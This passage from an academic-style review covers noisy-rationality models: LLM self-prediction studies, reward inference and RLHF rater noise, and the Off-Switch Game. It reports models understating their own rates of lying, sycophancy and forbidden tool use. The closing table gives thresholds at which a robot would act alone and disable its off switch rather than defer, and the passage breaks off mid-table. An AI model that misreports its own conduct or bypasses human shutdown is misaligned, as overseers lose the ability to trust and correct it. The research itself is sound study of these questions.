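Researchers can instead estimate λ from a model's choices, as they do for people. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports that in 2025 Jia and colleagues fitted truncated QRE to 22 language models in 13 one-shot games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun made their own estimates from a bluffing game. Each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. For the five models with usable data, the estimates of λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

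Pechon-Elkins and Chun advise against treating these numbers as degrees of rationality. All the data were sampled at temperature 1, so the estimates mix the models' preferences with sampling noise. The fit also used a different payoff formula from the game the models played. A simpler alternative that gave each model a fixed bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did. That rate could depend on how the game was described. With a private number of 3 or less, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under one description and about two-thirds of the time under two others with the same incentives. Haiku bluffed about 59% of the time under all three.

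In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about nine times out of ten, yet the fitted λ was at or very near zero, the value for random play. Once the other player was cooperating, defection mostly scored higher under the payoff formula, and logit choice cannot describe a player who reliably takes the lower-scoring option.

The first version of the paper reported a λ of 1.10 for another model, Kimi K2, in the same game. In 78% of its turns, Kimi K2 used up its token limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate because it measured the software's default.

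*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the fit of QRE with that of models in which players respond noisily to a fixed belief or reason in steps. For the language model GPT-OSS, the QRE equations had more than one solution in six games, so predictions for those games also depend on which solution the analyst selects. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a version of QRE for games between people and AI systems, and its AI data are one-shot decisions by language models.

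None of these fits to one-shot games, including those with truncated QRE, has a term for what a model expects of itself.

### The claim of privileged self-access

When a model's choice varies from run to run, a correct self-prediction assigns each option a probability that matches how often the model chooses it over many runs. A model that predicts 75% for an option but chooses it 98% of the time overestimates its own randomness, like the people in Chakraborty and Kendall's experiment. A model that predicts 99% but chooses the option 80% of the time underestimates its randomness. A model can also make the separate mistake of mispredicting which option it chooses most often.

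Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) claim in *Looking Inward* that language models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They asked models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a choice would favour wealth, without reasoning first. Initially, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 49%.

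To find out whether this required inside knowledge, they trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to behave differently without telling it about the change. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35% of the time and its old behaviour 22%.

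One of their tests nearly measures how well a model predicts its own randomness. They ran 1,000 prompts 20 times each at T = 1 and did the same with the questions about hypothetical answers. For example, if a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70% of the time. In a task about animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. Training a model to predict a different model reduced the gap only to 21.3. The improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answers and didn't show how often the model would answer differently.

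An average gap of this kind is unsigned, so it does not show whether the models expected too much randomness or too little. The predicted frequencies also come from repeated answers rather than stated probabilities. A model could produce them by imagining one answer each time and reporting that answer's second letter, and no single reply would show how uncertain the choice was.

Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior disappeared in harder cases. They could not predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

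Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, challenged the claim because models had shown strong signs of introspection only after special training, and because the earlier comparison did not control for how similar the two models were. A second model may predict the first one badly just because it would behave differently itself, so a fair test needs an observer that behaves much like the model being predicted. With that control and no special training, they found no evidence of privileged access. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the models that failed as smaller ones. The 2025 experiment tested knowledge of language rather than repeated choices, so it does not show how much randomness models expect from themselves.

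### Predicting a choice before reasoning about it

An agent that plans ahead must often predict decisions it will later think about at length. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this without being trained to predict themselves. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. In the first condition, the model reasoned about the dilemma and then stated a probability of taking each option. In the second, it stated the probabilities immediately. In the third, it predicted, without reasoning, which probabilities it would state after reasoning. They averaged the results over ten runs.

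GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the answers it gave after reasoning, so it could apparently predict to some extent how reasoning would change its answers. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes tasks such as predicting a particular word of an answer, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

A simpler explanation for the result on dilemmas may be that asking for a prediction improves the model's quick judgement and so brings it closer to the considered one. This would not require any knowledge of how the model itself tends to decide. Naphade and colleagues found that asking a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. Imposing the same attention pattern on its immediate answers reproduced about a quarter of the change that the request produced.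 They suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis, as reasoning would.

The dilemma task compares two sets of stated probabilities and doesn't count choices. A model could correctly predict that it will state 70% for an option after reasoning, but then choose that option every time. It would get a perfect score even though its stated probabilities imply far more randomness than its choices show. This is realistic, because Foster's models usually behaved this way even when the prompt told them which probabilities to follow.

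### Self-descriptions and the outside view

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-prediction on behaviour that matters more in practice, such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. They measured how often twelve models behaved in these ways on nine benchmarks. Each benchmark contains several conditions, and a good prediction identifies the conditions where the behaviour is more common. In the benchmark on giving in to pressure, for example, the conditions are school and university subjects, and the behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one.

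The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model describes AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Model predicts itself from its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
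| A separate model predicts it from the same record | 0.28 |
| Model predicts itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model predicts AI agents in general after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Predictions improved with more information, but asking a model about itself gave no more accurate predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. After seeing the test questions, models predicted their own behaviour only 0.02 better than they predicted other models' behaviour. The best forecast was based on what other models had done, without asking the model at all.

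These averages would mean little if all models behaved alike. On a test of factual knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, so self-knowledge could add very little. On a benchmark where an agent handles airline bookings, the figure reached 97%, but self-predictions were still weak. Models' predictions from the test questions added a little to what other models' behaviour could explain (a partial correlation of 0.12), though Blandfort and Pawar caution that this could also come from reading the questions well. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable improvement in predicting themselves.

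The results do not necessarily contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict short answers to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network already represents such an answer while it processes the prompt, so training can teach it to report the answer. A rate across many situations is not represented in any one place, and the outcome of a long chain of reasoning may be similarly inaccessible before the model has written out the reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on records of their own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. As in AQRE, the right prediction is a fixed point, because it must describe the agent that makes it.

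Models understated how often they would behave badly. Their predictions from a description of the situation were 19 percentage points too low on average, and 42 points too low on a benchmark that pressures models to use forbidden tools. A bias towards flattering themselves fits the errors better than models expecting their choices to be less random than they are. Asking about the model itself instead of AI agents in general lowered predicted rates of harmful behaviour and raised predicted scores on the knowledge test.

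Most of the measured rates also average over different questions. A model that gives in 30% of the time across questions about a subject may give in every time on the same 30% of them, or 30% of the time on each one. Only the second pattern is random in the sense of logit choice. Blandfort and Pawar did not separate these patterns, so their study does not show how well models predict their own randomness.

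### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Models that cannot predict their choice frequencies directly might still be able to infer their temperature, the setting that controls their sampling. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argued in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model can sometimes do this. A model has no direct access to its temperature, but it can read what it has written so far, and higher temperatures tend to produce odder text. At a temperature of 0.5, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 cited its consistent and focused responses and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. They used the example to illustrate the concept rather than to measure accuracy.

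In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text to a patient who learns of a fever from a thermometer, which anyone else could read as well. They had four models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of other models judging the same sentences.

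Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) builds on this idea in its own test of privileged access. Some models may pass a strict test for other internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that when researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity, the best models noticed it about 20% of the time, though that experiment did not involve predicting choices.

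Even if a model had access to its temperature, that would not be enough to predict its choices. Nemotron's choices changed a lot with reasoning at the same temperature, so predicting them would also depend on whether it was going to reason and which choice the reasoning would lead to.

### A repeated-choice test

None of these experiments establishes whether language models overestimate or underestimate how random their own choices are. A test would need to compare the probabilities a model states for its choices on a prompt with how often it makes those choices on the same prompt.

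In Foster's procedure, the experimenter fixes the model, the temperature and the amount of reasoning, and repeats one prompt many times, each time in a new conversation. The conversations must be separate because models that can see their earlier choices tend to balance them. When Foster told Gemma 4 to choose between two letters with equal probability and let it see its previous choices, all 48 of its ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Independent random choices would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48.

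For the other half, the experimenter shows the model the same prompt in another set of new conversations and asks how often it would choose each option over many runs. The question should state whether the model will reason before choosing. An appendix to *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses a similar question about a shopper choosing between brands of nappies. It varies the price of one brand, has the model state a percentage for each brand, and compares these percentages with the model's actual choices. But a prompt that casts the model as a shopper could elicit beliefs about shoppers, so a test of self-prediction should ask about the model itself.

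The experimenter can then compare the two sets of log-odds. If a model takes the better of two options 98% of the time but predicts 88%, its actual log-odds are 3.9 and its predicted log-odds are 2.0. Under logit choice, the prediction implies a λ about half the actual one. The usual problem of setting a scale for utility doesn't arise, because the utility difference is the same in both log-odds and cancels in their ratio.

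Predictions are harder to test when a model nearly always makes the same choice. A model that takes the same option in 40 runs out of 40 could still have up to a 7% chance of taking the other one, so 40 runs cannot show that a prediction of 95% is wrong. With 480 identical choices out of 480, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. The experimenter should also include choices on which the model varies, and analyse each wording and order of options separately, because pooling the orders can make a prediction of 50% look correct when the model just tends to pick the first option.

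To test whether an accurate answer required self-knowledge, researchers could ask the model the same question about AI models in general and have a similar model predict the target model's choices. Foster's results suggest that some models might overstate their randomness. In the 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the model calculated equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single move. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". A model that gave those probabilities as a forecast of its own choices would predict much more randomness than it showed. But Foster did not ask for forecasts, and a model can calculate what a player should do without expecting to do it.

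A further experiment could test whether the model uses its prediction when it plans. The experimenter could measure how often the model chooses each option from a menu, then let it choose between that menu and a lottery over the options with the same frequencies, as in Ke's test. The model could also choose between the menu and a sure payment. If it states that it will almost always choose correctly from the menu but still pays to avoid it, its stated prediction does not guide its decision to avoid the menu.

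## Inferring goals from people assumed to be noisily rational

An AI system that works for people has to predict its own choices and also know what those people want. Most goals are hard to write down as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and self-driving cars in busy cities as examples. In reward inference, the machine observes people's choices and estimates the formula behind them, so no one has to write it by hand. This formula is called a reward function, and it assigns a number to every outcome.

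This requires a model of how choices depend on rewards, and the usual one is logit choice, with β in place of λ. If r is a candidate reward function, a Boltzmann-rational person makes choice c with probability

$$P(c\mid r,\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate after the machine has seen the choice:

$$P(r\mid c)\propto P(c\mid r,\beta)\,P(r)$$

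Suppose a person picks option X over option Y, and the machine is considering two candidate rewards. Under the first, X is worse than Y by 2. Under the second, X is better by 2. The choice shifts the odds towards the second candidate by a factor of e^{2β}, so the size of the shift depends on the β that the machine assumes:

| Assumed β | Chance of picking X under the first candidate | Chance of picking X under the second | Shift in the odds |
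|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 99.75% | 403 |

When there are only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

This is the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers often prefer comparisons to demonstrations because comparisons are easier to give, the person doesn't have to be good at the task, and people don't always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

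### Overestimating and underestimating β

Many researchers leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked whether this matters in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If rewards can have any scale, a wrong β only rescales them, as explained earlier. A wrong β can matter more when the candidate rewards have a fixed scale, when there is little data, or when the machine combines choices with different noise levels.

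The example above shows that the two possible errors are not equally harmful. Researchers often score reward inference by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine assigns to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and a machine that ignores the choice and stays at 50% scores 0.69. The table gives the average log loss after one choice.

| Person's β | Assumed β | Average log loss |
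|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

If the machine underestimates β, it learns less than it could from the person's choices but still does better than if it had learned nothing. Overestimating β makes it do worse than if it had learned nothing, because it treats the person's mistakes as strong evidence. Observing more choices helps only gradually. If β is 0.5, there is a 12% chance that most of the person's first five choices will be wrong, and in that case a machine that assumes a β of 3 will favour the wrong reward by at least 403 to 1.

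Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations, where assuming too low a β did much less harm than assuming too high a β. Their simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares and gave three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and stops, where the person picks the moment to halt a robot. The researchers first estimated β from a calibration phase in which they knew the reward the person was pursuing. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1, and its results were nearly as good as those from the true β.

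Three propositions support this. As the assumed β rises, the machine becomes more confident in a smaller set of rewards. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the machine assumes.

The last proposition needs a restriction, because its proof depends only on how highly a reward values the chosen option, not on how it values the alternatives. Suppose the true reward favours the chosen option by 1 and a false candidate favours it by 3. With an assumed β of 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 73% and the false one gives it 95%. The false candidate therefore fits better, and more correct choices strengthen the error. The machine gets the direction of the preference right but exaggerates its strength.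 Underestimating β is therefore safer than overestimating it, but can still cause errors.

A default β can reverse a conclusion when the machine combines different kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues set β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons in one simulation. Suppose a person demonstrates one of two routes, choosing the one that is better by 2 under reward P and worse by 2 under reward Q. In a separate comparison, the person chooses an option that is better by 0.5 under Q and worse by 0.5 under P. With those correct values of β, the evidence favours Q by about 120 to 1. With a default β of 1 for both, it favours P by about 4.5 to 1.

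β also determines which questions are worth asking. Demonstrations might seem the most informative because the person chooses among all possible paths, but Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons tell the machine more when the person is very noisy. A noisy demonstrator will often wander onto a path that reveals little, whereas the machine can choose a comparison in which either answer is informative.

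They also tested seven people, who demonstrated and compared paths for five known rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the machine chose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to show how large these effects would be elsewhere, and fitting β is harder outside the laboratory, where researchers can't assign people known goals.

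### Systematic errors

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but systematic ones do not. If a bias leads someone to make the same wrong choice ten times, and each choice counts 7.4 to 1 against the true reward, the machine will favour the wrong reward by almost 500 million to 1.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this loss using simulated people with several kinds of bias. Some cared only about the near future. Others were too optimistic about chance events, overestimated their control over them, or judged an experience only by its best moment. The simulated people acted in 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 candidate rewards. The paper then compared reward inference using the correct model of the person's bias with inference using a Boltzmann-rational model with a β of 10.

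Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality reduced the machine's accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. Its accuracy varied only moderately from one bias to another when it had a correct model of the bias, but when it assumed Boltzmann-rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The machine infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

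Some biases made inference easier when the machine accounted for them. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whether or not they cared about speed. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. The three-step drivers' behaviour provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward, while the seven-step drivers' behaviour provided almost none. Logit noise can help in the same way. A perfectly rational person always takes the better option, whether it is better by 1 or by 3, but a person with a β of 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

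Ghosal and colleagues' results with biased people are more encouraging for the Boltzmann assumption. A fitted β worked better than the default for people who were short-sighted or focused on extreme moments, though not for optimists. A machine given the exact bias often did much better than one with a fitted β. The difference between the two papers may come partly from the fixed β of 10 in Chan and colleagues' tests, which produces very confident inferences. A lower β would limit the damage from a systematic error without correcting it.

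Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, was often enough for the machine to do better than it did with the Boltzmann assumption. For short-sighted people, even the wrong model of short-sightedness worked better than that assumption. All these people were simulated, so the results show what happens when the machine has roughly the right model, but not how to find that model for a real person.

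### What the person expects of their own later choices

The term "Boltzmann-rational" doesn't specify what a demonstrator expects of their own later choices, and researchers use it with three different assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a Boltzmann-rational person's action values by assuming that all later choices will be optimal. Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann-rational person averages over their own later mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues use the "soft" values of soft Q-learning, which treat later noise as taste shocks. These are the three ways of valuing a menu described earlier.

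The difference matters when a person avoids a route for fear of slipping. Suppose a safe route is worth 9 and a path beside a drop is worth 10 if the person reaches the end. At each of ten places on the path, they may step off by mistake and end up with 8. This has the same structure as the earlier ten-step task, so a person with a β of 1 who doesn't mind the path itself and correctly foresees their own mistakes takes the safe route 72% of the time.

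A machine observes this person take the safe route seven times and the path three times. Using β = 1, it compares two explanations. Either the person doesn't mind the path, or they dislike it, which makes every outcome there worth 2 less to them.

| What the machine thinks the person expects | Chance of the safe route if they don't mind the path | Chance if they dislike it | Conclusion after ten choices |
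|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect later choices | 27% | 73% | Dislikes the path, 55 to 1 |
| Taste shocks | 14% | 54% | Dislikes the path, about 2,400 to 1 |
| Their own mistakes | 72% | 95% | Doesn't mind the path, 26 to 1 |

Only the last conclusion is correct. A machine that reached either of the others might keep this person off a path they would happily use if it had a handrail. Observing more of the person's route choices would only make the machine more confident in its wrong conclusion.

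The effect is this large because the path has ten places to slip. With only one, as explained earlier, foresight would hardly affect the choice of route, and the machine would lose little by ignoring it. But people may expect more mistakes than they make, as Chakraborty and Kendall's subjects seemed to. The machine would then infer a high β from such people's accurate final choices, which would make it even more confident in its mistaken conclusion that their caution was dislike.

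The calibration phase that Ghosal and colleagues used could expose the problem. If the experimenter assigns a reward that does not penalize the path and the person still takes the safe route, dislike of the path is not the explanation. The experimenter would have to check which route the person chose, because fitting β alone would treat the detour as ordinary noise.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) built self-prediction into reward inference for a different kind of lapse. Its simulated people give too much weight to immediate rewards, so they may plan to eat at a vegetarian café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way. A naive person doesn't foresee this and takes the route past the shop, while a sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An observer who ignored self-prediction might wrongly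 infer that the sophisticated person likes long walks.

Evans and colleagues' program infers preferences, biases and self-prediction together. In one test, a person chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the program calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. In an experiment, 120 people judged similar behaviour, knowing that the person had previously favoured the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation for the naive route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation for the detour.

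The type of mistake a person makes also matters for inferring their goals. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes errors in carrying out a plan, such as dropping a block, from errors in making the plan or choosing the goal. The standard Boltzmann model covers only the first type, because it assumes the person has already worked out the value of every situation.

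### Formal results on wrong assumptions

Skalse and Abate (2022) determine exactly which wrong assumptions a reward inference method can tolerate with unlimited data. A method that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person but uses the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, and this is the only error for which they can guarantee a correct ranking. This is consistent with the results of Ghosal and colleagues, whose machine learned from only a few choices and had a prior over rewards of a fixed scale.

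If the machine needs only to identify the best policy, the person's choices can follow almost any noisy rule, provided that in every situation they take the best action more often than any other. "Best" means best for someone who will choose perfectly from then on. The person beside the drop violates this condition because they usually take the safe route, so even unlimited data would not correct the machine's mistake.

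The same problem arises for people who follow the maximum causal entropy model, a common alternative to Boltzmann-rationality. These people have the same entropy bonus as soft Q-learning agents, and may often take actions that would be worse if their later choices were perfect. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the bonus should exclude randomness in the environment, because rewarding it would make risky actions look attractive.

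Errors about the environment or the discount factor γ are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in γ, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022 they had expected a nearly correct γ to lead to a nearly correct reward, but left the question open.

Suppose, for example, that an option costs 900 now and returns 1,000 at the next step. If γ is 0.9, the option's net value is zero, so a machine that assumes this value predicts that the person will be indifferent to it. If the person's γ is really 0.91, the option is worth 10 to them and they will readily take it. The machine then has to attribute their choice to something else, such as a liking for the place where the option is available. With larger sums, an even smaller error in γ would cause the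 same mistake.

The result about the environment also applies to slips. A machine could treat a person's slips as part of the environment, like a slippery floor. If it misjudged how often the person expected to slip, its model of the environment would be wrong, and Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error of this kind can lead the machine to infer a very wrong reward.

A small error in measuring the person's behaviour can also have the same effect. With a β of 1, someone who prefers X by 0.02 chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers Y by 0.02 chooses X 49.5% of the time. The two behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Confusing them matters little if both are almost indifferent, but it matters more if they care a great deal and choose very noisily. We can't tell which is true from their choices alone.

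These worst-case results all show that a machine with slightly wrong assumptions can make serious errors, not that it usually will. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards could rule out some of the bad cases, as long as the true reward is still included.

### Raters who differ in noise or preferences

RLHF usually combines the comparisons of many people as if they came from one person with one β. This gives careful raters more influence. Suppose half the raters prefer response A by 1 unit of utility and have a β of 3, while the other half prefer B by 1 unit and have a β of 0.5. The two groups' preferences are equally strong, but A wins 67% of the comparisons because the second group often chooses against its own preference.

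Some methods therefore estimate β separately for each rater. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites Barnett and colleagues (2023) and Yamagata and colleagues (2024) for this approach. It also describes a method by Singhal and colleagues (2024) that adjusts β to the difficulty of the question, using signals such as how long the rater took. Estimating β for each rater would correct the example above, but a rater who seems careless may just care less about the difference between the options.

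Even raters with the same β can cause problems if their preferences differ in strength. Suppose 60% of raters value A at 0.3 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. On average, B is worth 0.36 and A only 0.18. B wins 54% of the comparisons when β is 1, but A wins 57% when β is 10. More reliable raters give a worse result because each person almost always picks their favourite, so their choices no longer show how strongly they prefer it.

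In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much average utility a developer can lose in this way. They describe the single reward model in RLHF as representing a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons. Like the single λ fitted to a mixed population, this user may not resemble anyone. They measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. Choosing A in the example gives a distortion of 2.

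If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when utilities range from 0 to 1. This is 1.08 for a β of 1, 2.5 for a β of 5 and 5 for a β of 10. The reason is that populations with different average utilities can produce exactly the same comparisons. Many answers from one person would reveal that person's utilities, but a single answer from each of many people does not, however many people take part.

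Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. When β is large, RLHF can have about twice as much distortion. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Under that constraint, the worst-case distortion of RLHF either grows exponentially with β or has no limit, depending on how the developer selects the pairs of responses to compare.

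Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. Their method gives users different responses depending on their groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison for each person. Their method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are modest, which suggests that real preferences can be much easier to combine than in the worst case. Both papers assume that everyone has the same β.

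### Lowering β where bias is likely

Horter and colleagues propose changing β for each answer instead. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's answer, and a formula converts this into

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

The threshold θ sets how likely bias must be to lower β, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

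They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. In the main test, they simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and trained a language model on this feedback. The model chose correctly 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with the adjusted β, and about 1.8% after training with any fixed β.

Every fixed β fails, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If 75% of raters choose the biased answer, the fitted reward must favour that answer, and changing β only changes the size of the difference in reward. For the reward to favour the correct answer, the β assigned to biased answers must be less than a third of the β assigned to correct ones.

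This works only if the language model can recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that it detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, accuracy hardly changed. The improvement therefore comes mostly from the language model identifying which answers to trust. No real raters took part, and every question had a correct answer, whereas many RLHF questions don't have one.

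β in this method also no longer means what it did in the logit formula. Because it depends on which answer the rater gave, the probabilities of the two possible answers need not add up to 1. It is really a weight that tells the training process how much to trust each answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model override what people say they prefer. They argue that their method does this only for biases that psychologists have studied for a long time.

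### Reasons to keep the simple assumption

The Boltzmann assumption is clearly false in detail, and Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human behaviour and data generated by the standard models. But assuming perfect rationality is worse because, as Skalse and Abate show, it tolerates no errors at all. Another advantage of the Boltzmann formula is that it applies to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops, so a machine can combine them with only one extra number for each type.

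Learning people's biases from data is difficult. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether it could be done with simulated demonstrators. The learned models usually did about as well as the better of two standard assumptions, perfect rationality and Boltzmann-rationality. They did better in some cases, such as with noisy demonstrators who overvalued immediate rewards, but one of the learning methods started by assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

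Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because someone who usually picks the better option under one reward behaves exactly like someone who usually picks the worse option under the opposite reward. In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate describe a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. A machine that learns the reward and the biases together from the same behaviour will always find some simple explanations that are badly wrong.

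The simple model is best justified for comparisons between finished outcomes, such as two complete responses from a chatbot. The rater has no later choices to make, so their expectations of themselves don't matter, and a cautious estimate of β limits the harm from random mistakes. For long demonstrations, the machine also needs a model of what people expect of their own later choices, and the ten-place path shows that a correct β cannot make up for getting that model wrong.

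## The assumption in arguments about oversight and power seeking

An AI system also needs an estimate of β when it decides whether to let a person overrule it. The more often the person intervenes for good reasons rather than at random, the more reason the system has to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a robot and a human.

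The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it isn't sure how good a certain action would be for her. It can act immediately, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the action's value, u, and decides by logit choice with rationality parameter β. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so a β of 0 in their paper means a perfectly rational human.)

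Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 3 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting alone then yields 1.5 on average. Deferring to a perfect human yields 2.1, because she blocks the action only when it is bad. A noisy human makes both kinds of mistake:

| Human's β | Allows the action if it is good | Allows it if it is bad | Value of deferring | Robot should act alone if its confidence that the action is good exceeds |
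|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 2.10 | never |
| 1 | 95% | 12% | 1.93 | 93% |
| 0.46 | 80% | 29% | 1.50 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 40% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 40% |

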